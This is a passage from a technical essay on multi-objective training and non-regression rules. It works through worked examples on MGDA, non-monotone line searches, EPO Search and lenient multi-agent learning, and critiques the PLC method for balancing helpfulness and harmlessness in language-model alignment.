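Rescaling the gradients takes less computation and is often enough. Just inside the circle, at (0.999, 0), plain MGDA puts 96 percent of the weight on the second loss, and the first loss falls by only 0.11 per unit of distance travelled. Dividing each gradient by its length beforehand makes the first loss fall about ten times faster over the same distance. In Vári-Kakas and colleagues' run, which started at (0.8, −0.2), the rescaled version came within 0.01 of the shared optimum after 319 steps. Rescaling cannot help exactly on the circle, where the gradient is zero, but a run with steps of finite size will rarely land there.

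### Limited reach

A strict rule can also prevent training from reaching the model someone wants, even when the optimiser is perfect and nothing is hidden. Suppose the available models achieve every pair of positive losses with $f_1 f_2 \ge 4$, so that the Pareto front is the curve $f_1 f_2 = 4$. If training starts at (4, 4), neither loss may exceed 4, so the only reachable points on the front are those with $f_1$ between 1 and 4. Each accepted improvement narrows this range. After a move to (3, 2), for example, only values of $f_1$ between 2 and 3 remain. Training that starts on the front, such as at (2, 2), cannot move.

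Oddly, a worse starting model leaves more choice. From (10, 10), every front point with $f_1$ between 0.4 and 10 is still available.

The final model is not dominated here, so whether it is a failure depends on what the developer wanted. If the developer gives the first loss a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the best point on the front is about (0.67, 6), with a weighted loss of 1.2. The best point within reach from (4, 4) is only slightly worse, at 1.3. With a weight of 0.99 on the first loss, the best point on the whole front scores 0.40, the best within reach scores 1.03, and a model stuck at (2, 2) scores 2. So the rule raises the weighted loss most when the developer cares mainly about one objective and the starting model already does well on another. Someone who regards the current level of both objectives as a promise to users would say the rule is working as intended.

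MGDA can narrow the choice further. In a synthetic example in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019), all ten MGDA runs ended in the middle part of the front. The paper's own method divides the space of losses into sectors, one for each kind of trade-off a user might want. For each sector, it first moves a randomly initialised network into the sector, even if some tasks' losses rise on the way. It then looks for steps that lower all the losses together while the network stays in the sector. The method therefore applies non-regression only after it has made the trade-off. That order suits a network with no users yet, but it is harder to defend for a released model, because the first phase could take away something people rely on.

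### Randomising between models removes the traps

The barrier and the valley both involve moving a single model's parameters. Neither can trap developers who are also allowed to choose at random between whole models.

Suppose a chatbot runs on policy $\pi$, and another policy $\pi'$ dominates it. At the start of each conversation, the system uses $\pi'$ with probability $t$ and $\pi$ otherwise. If $R_k$ is the expected reward on objective $k$, the mixture earns

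$$(1-t)\,R_k(\pi) + t\,R_k(\pi')$$

Since $\pi'$ is at least as good on every objective, raising $t$ from 0 to 1 never lowers any of them. A staged release follows this path by giving the new model to a growing share of users.

In the barrier example, if the losses are averages over conversations, using the $x = 3$ model for a fraction $t$ of conversations and the $x = 0$ model for the rest gives a first loss of $9(1-t)$ and a second loss of zero throughout. Averaging the two models' parameters instead gives $x = 3t$, which crosses the barrier. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, make a similar point about rewarded soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. The known optimality proof requires each reward to be quadratic in the parameters, which they consider too restrictive for general decision problems.

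The argument also applies to $J_k$, the reward minus a KL penalty. KL divergence is convex in the policy, so a mixture never pays a larger penalty than the average of what its two parts pay. If $\pi_t$ is the mixture, then

$$J_k(\pi_t) \;\ge\; (1-t)\,J_k(\pi) + t\,J_k(\pi') \;\ge\; J_k(\pi)$$

If the penalty is positive and the two policies differ, every objective rises at first, including any on which $\pi'$ only ties with $\pi$. One of them may peak and then fall before $t$ reaches 1. A strict rule that compares each point with the one before would halt at that peak, where the policy is already better than $\pi$. If some other policy dominates the one at the peak, a new harmless path starts from there. So when all possible policies are allowed, training can get stuck only at Pareto-optimal ones.

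Randomising also changes which models count as Pareto optimal. In the opening table of four models, the strict rule forbade moving from B, with scores of 70, 75 and 65, to D. But sending 12 percent of conversations to C and the rest to D gives averages of about 70, 86 and 79, which dominate B. Whether B is dominated therefore depends on what the developer is willing to deploy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies finite decision problems with $K$ objectives and proves that some best policy is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic ones, for any user's scoring rule that always rewards improving one objective while the others stay unchanged.

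The drawback is that the 12 percent of conversations that go to C get a harmlessness score of 60, which the average obscures. Anyone who adopted the rule to protect each group or prompt has to apply the argument with a separate objective for each, and then far fewer policies dominate the current policy.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, work out a small example in which this matters. An agent moves between two states, choosing one of two actions at each step and collecting rewards on two objectives. It switches state half the time, whichever action it takes. In the first state, the actions earn (1, 5) and (5, 1) on the two objectives. In the second state, they earn (10, 1) and (5, 2). Rewards at each step count half as much as those at the step before. At first, the agent picks both actions equally often in each state.

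If the agent changes its behaviour in only one state, one objective always gets worse, so a training method that adjusts one state at a time would stall. But if the agent raises the probability of the first action to 0.6 in the first state and to 1 in the second, both objectives improve for runs that begin in the first state, with total reward going from (8.25, 5.25) to (8.9, 5.6). Runs that begin in the second state, however, now earn 3.2 on the second objective instead of 3.75. Lu and colleagues show that, with this discounting, no change improves both objectives for both starting states. Training therefore stays at the original policy if neither objective may get worse from either starting state, but it can improve the policy if only the average over the two states is protected.

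Their general results extend the mixture argument to such many-step problems, for finite numbers of states and actions. The set of average rewards that single policies can achieve is convex, so one policy that randomises its actions can replace drawing a policy at random at the start. One of their proofs uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Expected rewards are linear in this measure, and the average of two policies' measures is the measure of some third policy. Duality results in constrained reinforcement learning use the same fact. They also prove a local version, which says that if a policy is not the best for any choice of weights, even negative ones, then some arbitrarily similar policy improves every objective's average reward at once.

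Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for some weighted sum, but in practice weighted sums still miss most of the front. Nearly all weights select one of the deterministic policies at the corners of the set, and a small error in the weights can make the solution jump from one corner to another. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for randomness, which rounds off the corners so that each set of weights selects one point and nearby weights select nearby points. The KL penalty should have a similar effect in language-model training because it is also strictly curved.

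### Why a neural network can still get stuck

The mixture argument takes for granted that training can move through the space of policies in any direction. In reality, training moves a network's parameters, and the policy changes only in the ways that those parameters allow. If $D$ is the matrix of derivatives of the answer probabilities with respect to the parameters, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_k = D^{\top} \nabla_\pi J_k$$

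Even if the gradients on the right share a direction that improves every objective, the gradients on the left can cancel when no parameter step changes the probabilities in roughly that direction. Training then halts at a dominated model. In the barrier example, each available policy corresponds to a single value of $x$, so training cannot reach a policy that uses the model at $x = 3$ for only a tenth of conversations.

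A larger network may be able to represent the mixture but move towards it very slowly. Suppose the barrier model has a second parameter $z$, and the system uses the model at $x = 3$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the model at $x = 0$ otherwise. Training can now move towards the mixture without making any objective worse. But if $z$ starts at −10, that probability is about 0.00005, and the first loss at first falls at a rate of only about 0.0004 as $z$ grows. Training is slow here but not stuck, so training for longer or taking a larger step would solve the problem.

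Several theorems say when parameters do no harm. They concern a single objective, but they carry over. At a Pareto stationary point, the weights $\alpha_i$ define a weighted sum with a zero gradient. If every stationary point of every weighted sum is a global optimum, the point is at least weakly Pareto optimal. The theorems therefore need conditions under which no false optimum exists:

- *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the objective is almost always non-convex in the parameters, and relies on *gradient dominance*, the inequality with the constant $\mu$ that Lu and Jiang used to analyse slow training. If $\mu$ is above zero, a zero gradient implies a global optimum.
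- *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) rules out false optima if parameters and occupancy measures match one to one, along with some regularity conditions. Ordinary neural networks violate this, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters and leaves the policy as it was.
- *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) assumes in effect that the network can always shift its occupancy measure slightly towards that of an optimal policy without leaving a neighbourhood of the current one. This is the mixture path again, this time as an assumption about the network.

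It is unknown how closely a large language model satisfies any of these conditions. Having billions of parameters probably helps, because it gives training more ways to change the answer probabilities. This is a reason to expect fewer traps than the one-parameter example suggests, but it doesn't prove there are fewer.

One response is to plan each update in the space of occupancy measures, where the problem is convex. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) does this and then translates the result into a change of policy. The translated update multiplies each action's current probability by a factor that depends on the action's estimated value, with a KL penalty for moving far from the current policy. The translation is exact when the values are exact and the policy is stored as a table of probabilities. A deep network can only approximate it,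 so the old problem returns as approximation error.

### What proofs about multi-objective training establish

Work on training neural policies mostly aims only for stationarity, and does so explicitly. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard in the non-convex problems that neural networks create, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm combines MGDA with a target that minimises the largest weighted shortfall. Users can adjust the weights to steer towards different parts of the front, including parts that a weighted sum cannot reach. With suitable learning rates, the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of stationarity grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The earlier *Finite-Time Convergence and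 Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gave the first such finite-time analysis, also for stationarity.

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trains language-model agents that use tools. Its convergence theorem shows that, if the returns are smooth enough, training settles towards points where no direction improves all objectives to first order. This condition is weaker than the Pareto optimality named in the title, and both $x = 0$ in the barrier example and (1, 0) in the valley satisfy it.

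*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim. It trains one language model that takes a user's weights for the objectives as input and adjusts its behaviour to match, and it proves that this model recovers the entire Pareto front. In experiments with up to ten objectives, the trained models produced convex fronts, as the theory for unrestricted policies predicts. The proof assumes that the model can represent every distribution over answers and that training reaches the maximum of the combined objective for every set of weights. The paper describes both assumptions as easy to satisfy, but the second already assumes that training never gets stuck, so the theorem cannot be used as evidence that it doesn't.

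## What is gained by letting an objective worsen for a while?

The usual safeguard against bad steps when minimizing a single loss is Armijo's rule, the test of sufficient progress that Fliege and colleagues' line search applies to every objective. The rule prevents runaway steps, but it can also reject good ones. This matters most for Newton's method, which uses both slope and curvature to step directly to the estimated minimum.

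Grippo, Lampariello and Lucidi (1986), in *A Nonmonotone Linesearch Technique for Newton's Method*, loosened the test. Their rule compares the new loss with the highest of the last few values instead of the latest one:

$$f(\theta_{k+1}) \;\le\; \max_{0\le j\le M} f(\theta_{k-j}) \;-\; \rho\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the predicted fall and $\rho$ is a small fraction. This *non-monotone line search* lets the loss rise from one step to the next. In their tests, it could save many line searches and loss evaluations. *A Nonmonotone Line Search Technique and Its Application to Unconstrained Optimization* (Zhang and Hager, 2004) replaced the maximum with a running average. If the loss drops from 10 to 6 and the average weights both values equally, the next step may raise the loss to almost 8.

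Under either rule, the loss never exceeds its starting value, because each new value is capped by a maximum or average of earlier accepted values. A model can therefore be worse than its predecessor, but never worse than the starting model. These rules are not always an improvement. Dai (2002), in *On the Nonmonotone Line Search*, found a numerical drawback in the original rule and suggested going back to Armijo's test in some situations.

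### Good steps along a curved constraint

The clearest case for letting an objective worsen for a while comes from problems with a curved constraint. In a standard example, $(x, y)$ must lie on the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, and the loss is $2(x^2+y^2-1) - x$. The best point is (1, 0), where the loss is −1. A Newton-type method replaces the circle with its tangent line, minimises a quadratic model of the problem along that line, and repeats.

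| Full steps taken | Point | Distance to best point | Loss | Constraint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.63 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.16, 0.12) | 0.20 | −0.44 | 0.36 |
| 2 | (1.017, 0.002) | 0.017 | −0.95 | 0.034 |
| 3 | (1.0001, 0.0000) | 0.0001 | −1.00 | 0.0003 |

The first step removes two thirds of the distance but raises both the loss and the constraint error, so any test that adds the two with positive weights rejects it. Panier and Tits explain in *Avoiding the Maratos Effect by Means of a Nonmonotone Line Search* that methods of this family converge very fast only if they take full steps near the solution, and that the line searches that guarantee convergence can prevent those steps. This is called the *Maratos effect*. The geometry is much the same in the curved valley, where a tangent step that made good progress also left the circle slightly.

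*The watchdog technique for forcing convergence in algorithms* (Chamberlain, Powell and colleagues, 1982) describes one remedy. The method occasionally accepts a full step that fails the test, and backtracks later if the expected progress does not follow. If the test score in the example is the loss plus twice the constraint error, it rises from −0.80 to 0.28 and then falls to −0.88, so a watchdog that waits two steps keeps both steps. Of the methods in this section, this one is the closest to a rule for temporary regressions, because it sets a deadline for the loss to recover.

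Panier and Tits instead avoid the Maratos effect with Grippo and colleagues' rule. Their sequel, *Avoiding the Maratos Effect by Means of a Nonmonotone Line Search II*, handles inequality constraints. The loss may rise for a while, but every point satisfies the constraints.

### An allowance for each objective

Pinheiro and Grapiglia (2024), in *Universal nonmonotone line search method for nonconvex multiobjective optimization problems*, extend the idea to several objectives. The update vector $v$ is still a common descent direction, such as MGDA's. A step of size $\eta$ passes if

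$$f_i(\theta - \eta v) \;\le\; f_i(\theta) - \rho\,\eta\, g_i\cdot v + \nu_i \qquad\text{for every } i$$

where $\nu_i \ge 0$ is the allowance for objective $i$ at that step. With all allowances at zero, this is the strict line search.

The method can also require at least $m$ of the objectives to pass with no allowance. Any $m$ objectives can satisfy this condition, so a different one may worsen at each step. A developer who wants to protect harmlessness in particular can set its allowance to zero at every step and keep allowances for the others.

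Their main theorem says that if each objective's allowances have a finite sum, the method needs at most the same order of steps as the strict one to get close to Pareto stationarity. The proof is short when the gradients change at a bounded rate. Since $g_i\cdot v \ge \|v\|^2$, every accepted step satisfies

$$f_i(\theta_k) - f_i(\theta_{k+1}) + \nu_{i,k} \;\ge\; \rho\,\eta_k\,\|v_k\|^2$$

As in the strict line search, the step size never falls below some fixed $\eta_{\min}$. Suppose the update vector stays longer than $\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps. Adding up the inequalities cancels all the losses in between, and with $f_i^*$ as a lower bound on the loss,

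$$T\,\rho\,\eta_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; f_i(\theta_0) - f_i^* + \sum_k \nu_{i,k}$$

So $T$ grows at most like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does under the strict rule. The allowances only add a constant to the right-hand side, which makes the bound slightly worse. The theorem shows that leniency does little harm in the worst case, but it gives no reason to expect leniency to help.

The sum of the allowances also limits how far an objective can end up above its starting loss. A fixed tolerance adds up to the $n\varepsilon$ drift in the same way, but here the allowances shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Pinheiro and Grapiglia prove a weaker convergence result that only needs the allowances to shrink to zero. Allowances of $1/k$ meet that condition, but their sum is infinite, so they put no limit on the total regression. A developer who wants to stay close to the baseline therefore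 needs allowances with a finite sum, even though the weaker convergence result doesn't require one.

### Leniency has to come before training gets stuck

The theorem guarantees only Pareto stationarity. Since $v$ is zero at a stationary point, no allowance, however large, can restart training there. But an allowance can let training move past a poor stationary point before it settles there.

The barrier problem shows how delicate this is. Its traps cover every $x$ from 0 to 1.5, so we start just outside them at $x = -0.1$, where the losses are 9.61 and 0.096. MGDA's update vector there is −1.984. At the first step only, we give the halving line search an allowance for the second loss to worsen.

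| Allowance | Training stops at | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x$ = 0.024 | 8.86 | 0.005 |
| 4 | $x$ = 0.892 | 4.44 | 3.54 |
| 4.5 | $x$ = 3 | 0 | 0 |

With an allowance of 4.5, the full step lands at $x = 1.884$, beyond the peak, and the next step reaches the best model. If the allowance is 4 instead, the test rejects the full step and accepts half of it, which lands inside the trap, where the second loss stays at 3.54. The slightly smaller allowance makes a temporary regression permanent, and nobody knows the height of such a barrier in advance.

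Pinheiro and Grapiglia's own rule borrows from the Metropolis criterion, which physicists use to decide when a simulation may move to a state of higher energy:

$$\nu_i = \sigma_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max\{\gamma,\ \text{rise in } f_i\}}{\tau_k}\right)$$

The "temperature" $\tau_k$ falls towards zero as training goes on, and the allowance is smaller for larger rises. They tested the rule on 15 problems with two objectives and four variables. One objective was always the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in ripples, which has about 14,600 local minima in the region they searched. With 81 starting points per problem, each method had 1,215 runs.

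Only the Metropolis-style rule needed fewer steps than the strict method. It also found more points that no other method's results dominated. A rule that compares each objective with a running average, in the style of Zhang and Hager, reached stationarity in more runs than the strict method but was not faster. A hybrid that required a strict fall in one of the two objectives was not faster either.

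These problems suit leniency because one objective has many shallow traps. The formula caps each allowance at the objective's full starting value on the first step, 1/256 of it on the second and 1/6,561 on the third, so nearly all the leniency comes on the first step. Unlike the averaging rule, the Metropolis rule can let an objective rise above its starting value, which may be part of why it did better. The Metropolis rule would still fail on the barrier above, because the second loss starts at 0.096 and its allowance can't exceed that.

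All these methods still need a line search, which is rarely practical in large-scale training. Nguyen and Tran (2025), in *A Steepest Gradient Method with Nonmonotone Adaptive Step-sizes*, minimise the largest of several functions without one. Their method takes each step whether or not it passes the descent test, and after a failure it multiplies the step size by a fixed factor below one. They prove that only finitely many steps fail, since endless failures would shrink the step size to zero, and short enough steps always pass. But the proof assumes smooth gradients only in the region where the largest function is no higher than at the start, and a failed step can leave that region. The test also checks only the largest function, so the others can rise without failing it.

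### Keeping a collection of models

Leniency is safer when a developer keeps several models. Mansueto (2025), in *A Nonmonotone Front Descent Method for Bound-Constrained Multi-Objective Optimization*, trains a collection of models, none of which dominates another, to approximate the Pareto front. In the strict version, a refinement step must improve the model it starts from on every loss. Mansueto's version also keeps an older, generally worse reference collection, and it accepts a step that improves every loss relative to a reference model that is no better than the current one. The new model can therefore be worse than the one it came from.

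The method builds the reference collection from whichever of the last few collections has the smallest *hypervolume*, the volume of the region of scores that a collection dominates. Once a model enters the reference collection, every later collection contains some model at least as good on every loss. Individual models can therefore get worse without the developer losing what the reference models offered, although different users may then need different models.

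The strict and lenient versions performed similarly on problems with up to 30 variables. On larger problems, the lenient version was clearly better, taking longer steps and needing fewer loss evaluations per point. This is encouraging for neural networks, but the largest problem had 5,000 variables and exact losses. The lenient version also has a weaker convergence guarantee. In the strict version, the whole sequence of collections approaches Pareto stationarity. Mansueto proves this only for a subsequence in the lenient version, so the other collections may be further from stationarity.

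### Controlled ascent

Some methods let a loss rise and are not designed to bring it back down. EPO (exact Pareto optimal) Search trains towards a trade-off that the user specifies. The method first appeared in *Multi-Task Learning with User Preferences* (2020), which calls the deliberate rises "controlled ascent". *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2021) gives a fuller account.

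The user sets a positive number $r_i$ for each loss, larger for losses that matter more. The goal is a Pareto-optimal model at which

$$r_1 f_1 = r_2 f_2 = \dots = r_m f_m$$

At each step the method decides how fast each loss should fall. Call these target rates $a_i$, where a negative rate means that the loss should rise. It then looks for an update $v = \sum_i \beta_i g_i$ that comes closest to them:

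$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_i (g_i\cdot v - a_i)^2, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1$$

MGDA's weights cannot be negative, but these can, so an update may deliberately climb one loss's gradient. While the losses are out of proportion, the target rates are

$$a = f - \frac{f\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t, \qquad t = (1/r_1, \dots, 1/r_m)$$

which points the losses along the shortest path to the requested proportions. Once they are close to those proportions, the method sets $a = f$ and all the losses fall together.

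In the earlier example, the available models have positive losses with $f_1 f_2 \ge 4$. Someone who sets $r = (9, 1)$ wants the model at about (0.67, 6), which a strict rule can't reach from (4, 4) because the second loss would have to rise from 4 to 6. At (4, 4), EPO Search gives target rates of decrease of 3.51 and −0.39, so the first loss should fall nine times as fast as the second rises.

When training starts on the Pareto front, for example at losses of (2, 2), Mahapatra and Rajan alternate between steps whose target rates of change are perpendicular to the vector of current losses and steps that push all the losses down. At (2, 2), the target rates have one loss falling as fast as the other rises, and training can follow the front to (0.67, 6).

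But the second loss has tripled permanently, and only the numbers the user chose can justify this trade. A temporary regression needs no such choice, because no loss is worse by the end. A lasting trade and a temporary regression look the same halfway through training, when one score is down and another is up. A watchdog would wait for the second loss to recover and, when it didn't, undo the whole move.

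Mahapatra and Rajan prove that the largest of the products $r_i f_i$ never rises if steps are small enough and the gradients are linearly independent, which limits how far any loss can climb. In the example, the products at (4, 4) are 36 and 4, so the second loss could climb to 36 without breaking the guarantee, far above the 6 that the user wants. When training starts on the front, the method drops the condition that keeps the largest product from rising, because the loss with the largest product may itself need to rise.

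A further theorem covers Pareto-optimal starting points, where the gradients cannot be linearly independent. Under a weaker condition on the gradients, the update is zero only at the requested trade-off, so training doesn't stop elsewhere on the front. Here "Pareto optimal" means locally Pareto optimal. If a user of the barrier model asks for equal losses and starts at $x = 0$, the method using the formula above settles at $x = 1$. Both losses are 4 there, which meets the request, but both are zero at $x = 3$. Controlled ascent can climb into a barrier and stop partway because it moves toward the requested ratio without using any information about the losses on the other side.

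The experiments show that EPO Search reaches requested trade-offs. Mahapatra and Rajan trained a small network of 31,910 parameters to recognise two pictures within one image, using three datasets and five preference settings. EPO Search was more accurate in every run than Pareto Multi-Task Learning, which divides the space of losses into sectors, and it came closer to the requested ratios. A version of EPO Search that traces the Pareto front gave the closest approximation on four of six mathematical test problems. On the other two, it came second to an evolutionary algorithm that took far longer, in one case 222 seconds against 2.9.

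### Pareto navigation

*Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (Ye and Liu, 2021) replaces the requested ratio with any smooth criterion $F$, such as the distance from a set of target scores. While the shortest mixture of gradients is longer than a threshold, the method applies a non-regression rule that requires every loss to fall at a minimum rate. Among the updates that satisfy this rule, it picks the one closest to the gradient of $F$. Once the mixture is shorter than the threshold, the method drops the rule and minimises $F$, even if some losses rise. It restores the rule if the model moves too far from stationarity.

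Pareto Multi-Task Learning first trades some objectives against others and then protects all of them. Ye and Liu reverse the order. They prove that once training has come near stationarity, the model will always be at least as good on every loss as some nearly stationary model. That may not be the model training produced when it first came near stationarity, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular level of performance.

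Ye and Liu also compared the methods on the same three image datasets, training five models each time to cover the front. EPO Search did worse than plain weighted sums on all three, landing farther from a reference front in test accuracy.

| Method | Multi-MNIST | Multi-Fashion | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.110 |
| EPO Search | 0.065 | 0.211 | 0.385 |
| MGDA after weighted-sum training | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.049 |
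| Pareto navigation | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.046 |

This measures how well five models cover the front, but EPO Search aims for particular ratios, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. The MGDA row is more informative. Those models trained for 60 passes through the data on weighted sums with different weights, then for 40 passes on MGDA. At least in this experiment, strict descent did nearly as well as Pareto navigation, the more flexible method, once training without the non-regression rule had spread the models across different trade-offs.

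## Does leniency improve the alignment of language models?

Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), which Tan and colleagues released in April 2026, tries to use temporary regressions in language-model training. It lets an answer hurt one objective if the other objectives gain enough. In the published tests, PLC produced better models than several rival methods. It is much less clear that temporary regressions led to the improvement, because Tan and colleagues describe no run in which an objective fell and then recovered.

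### Lenient teammates

The idea of leniency comes from research on teams of learning agents. In the climbing game, a standard test, two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff. The rows of the payoff table are one agent's choices and the columns are the other's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

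Both agents should choose A, which would earn them 11. Early in training, however, each agent's partner chooses more or less at random. Against such a partner, the row agent earns an average of −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, while the column agent earns −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore drift to C, where they earn only 5. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*, meaning that agents prefer a worse joint outcome because their own action in it earns more on average against arbitrary partner choices. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested two learning methods on this game, and both ended at C, even though one of them evaluated actions using both agents' choices.

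When both agents choose C, one of them can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to B, and the other can then raise it to 7 by doing the same. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this climb from C to B. At 7, neither agent can gain by changing alone. If the agents change one at a time, they can reach 11 only through a joint choice with a payoff of 0 or less, so the team faces a barrier much like the one in the one-parameter model.

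*Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013; extended from a 2006 conference poster) proposes that agents ignore most low payoffs early in training and fewer later. An agent that judges each action by its best result so far scores A at 11, B at 7 and C at 6 or less, so it prefers A. In one test, the payoffs formed a wide hill that peaked at 950 and a narrow hill that peaked at 1,050. Agents that tried each action with a single partner action averaged 960 over 250 runs, so most had presumably climbed the lower hill. Agents that kept the best result from ten partner actions at first, and later from two, averaged 1,047, which was better than any fixed number of partner actions achieved.

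Later work supports the same conclusion. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports that a method with optimistic updates got a return of 275 on a repeated climbing game, while three other methods got 150 to 175. Returns of 275, 150 and 175 are in the same proportion as payoffs of 11, 6 and 7. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) uses equations from evolutionary game theory to map which starting points lead lenient agents to the best outcome and which do not.

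Leniency has known weaknesses, though. If payoffs are partly random, an agent that looks only at its best results will favour actions that happened to get lucky. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) address this by having agents gradually shift from using the best payoff to using the average. The cautious choice can also be the right one. If a partner who normally chooses A slips to B one time in ten, the average payoff from A falls from 11 to 6.9, slightly less than the 7 available at B. Panait, Sullivan and Luke acknowledge that overgeneralisation favours robust solutions over optimal ones, and that some problems need robust solutions.

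### From teammates to objectives

PLC treats each objective as a player in a cooperative game. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sampled answer, it does the following:

1. A network with one output per objective estimates a separate advantage $A_k$ for each objective $k$.
2. For each objective, PLC adds up the weighted advantages of all the others. This is the *coalition surplus*:

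$$S_{-k} = \frac{1}{\|w_{-k}\|}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j A_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the user's weight on objective $j$, and $w_{-k}$ is the list of all weights except that of $k$.

3. If objective $k$ loses from the token while the surplus is zero or more, PLC shrinks the loss by multiplying it by a *mask*:

$$m_k = \frac{2}{1+e^{S_{-k}/\tau}}$$

Otherwise the mask is 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the mask responds to a surplus.

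4. The masked sum $\sum_k w_k m_k A_k$ replaces the usual advantage in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how far one update can change the policy.

Suppose a token has a helpfulness advantage of 0.4, both weights are one half and the temperature is 0.05. The mask on a harmlessness loss is then about 0.0007, whether the harmlessness advantage is −0.2 or −5, because the surplus excludes the losing objective's own loss. The table shows the combined advantage in each case. Training makes a token more likely if its combined advantage is positive.

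| Harmlessness advantage | Weighted sum | PLC, temperature 0.5 | PLC, temperature 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| −5 | −2.30 | −1.35 | 0.20 |

At the lower temperature, PLC would discourage the token only if the harmlessness advantage fell to about −600. The user's weights offer little protection. With only two objectives, dividing by $\|w_{-k}\|$ cancels the weight, so the mask stays at 0.0007 even if the user puts 90 percent of the weight on harmlessness. The combined advantage for the very harmful token is then still positive, at 0.04, whereas a weighted sum would give −4.46.

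PAMA, by He and Maghsudi, does the opposite and learns nothing from a sample that is worse than expected on even one objective. At low temperature, PLC learns from a token if either of two objectives improves, and nearly ignores the other objective.

The comparison with teammates does not hold for language models. When an agent in the climbing game chooses A and receives −30, the loss comes from the partner's choice and disappears once the partner learns to choose A too. A language model has no such partner because one policy writes the whole answer, and a harmful sentence stays harmful even after that policy has learned to be helpful. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they use leniency to reconcile conflicting objectives, whereas it was originally used to cope with noise caused by teammates. But when a loss is real rather than misleading noise, forgiving it removes an accurate signal.

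PLC also uses no baseline and keeps no record of past scores. Its mask depends only on the current token's advantages, so it works the same way whether harmlessness is at its highest score yet or has been falling for a thousand updates. Unlike a watchdog method, PLC sets no deadline for recovery, and only the usual KL penalty keeps the model close to the earlier one.

### How the mask can punish a balanced answer

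Suppose a model can give three one-token answers to a question and starts by giving each a third of the time. With equal weights, a temperature of 0.05 and no KL penalty, the combined advantages are as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Weighted-sum advantage | PLC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
| Evasive | 0 | 10 | −0.33 | 2.33 |
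| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Policy-gradient training moves probability towards answers whose advantage is above the current average. Under PLC the average advantage is 1.78, and the balanced answer is below it, so that answer becomes less likely and both expected rewards fall from 5.33 towards 5. By the end of training, the policy gives the reckless answer half the time and the evasive answer the other half. It earns 5 on both objectives and is dominated by always giving the balanced answer, which would earn 6 on both. Training with a weighted sum leads to the balanced answer, as does MGDA, which takes the same step in this case.

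PLC fails in this case because its leniency helps the extreme answers, which are each weak on one objective, but not the balanced answer, which has no weak objective. The result is the same at a temperature of 0.5. Real rewards are less neatly opposed than these, and Tan and colleagues' trained models did well on both objectives, so the effect evidently did not determine their results. Still, PLC was designed to escape dominated models, yet it can lead training to one that a plain weighted sum avoids.

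### Does the theory identify traps?

Tan and colleagues want training to distinguish a dead end from a valley worth crossing. They look at directions that hurt objective $k$ and ask how much the other objectives could gain along them:

$$S^{-k}(\pi) = \max_{\|d\|\le 1}\; \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\nabla J_j\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla J_k\cdot d < 0$$

This is the gradient version of the surplus. The algorithm approximates it with the sum of advantages, which takes less compute. A model is in a *risk-averse equilibrium*, the paper's term for a trap, if the gradient of the weighted sum is zero and the surplus exceeds some threshold for at least one objective.

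A one-parameter example shows the problem with this definition. Take the objectives

$$J_1 = -x^2, \qquad J_2 = -(x-1)^2$$

with equal weights. At $x = 0.5$ their gradients are −1 and 1, which cancel in the weighted sum. A move to the right hurts $J_1$ and gives a surplus of 0.5. By the definition this is a trap for any threshold below 0.5. But $x = 0.5$ is Pareto optimal, since every other value of $x$ is worse on one of the objectives.

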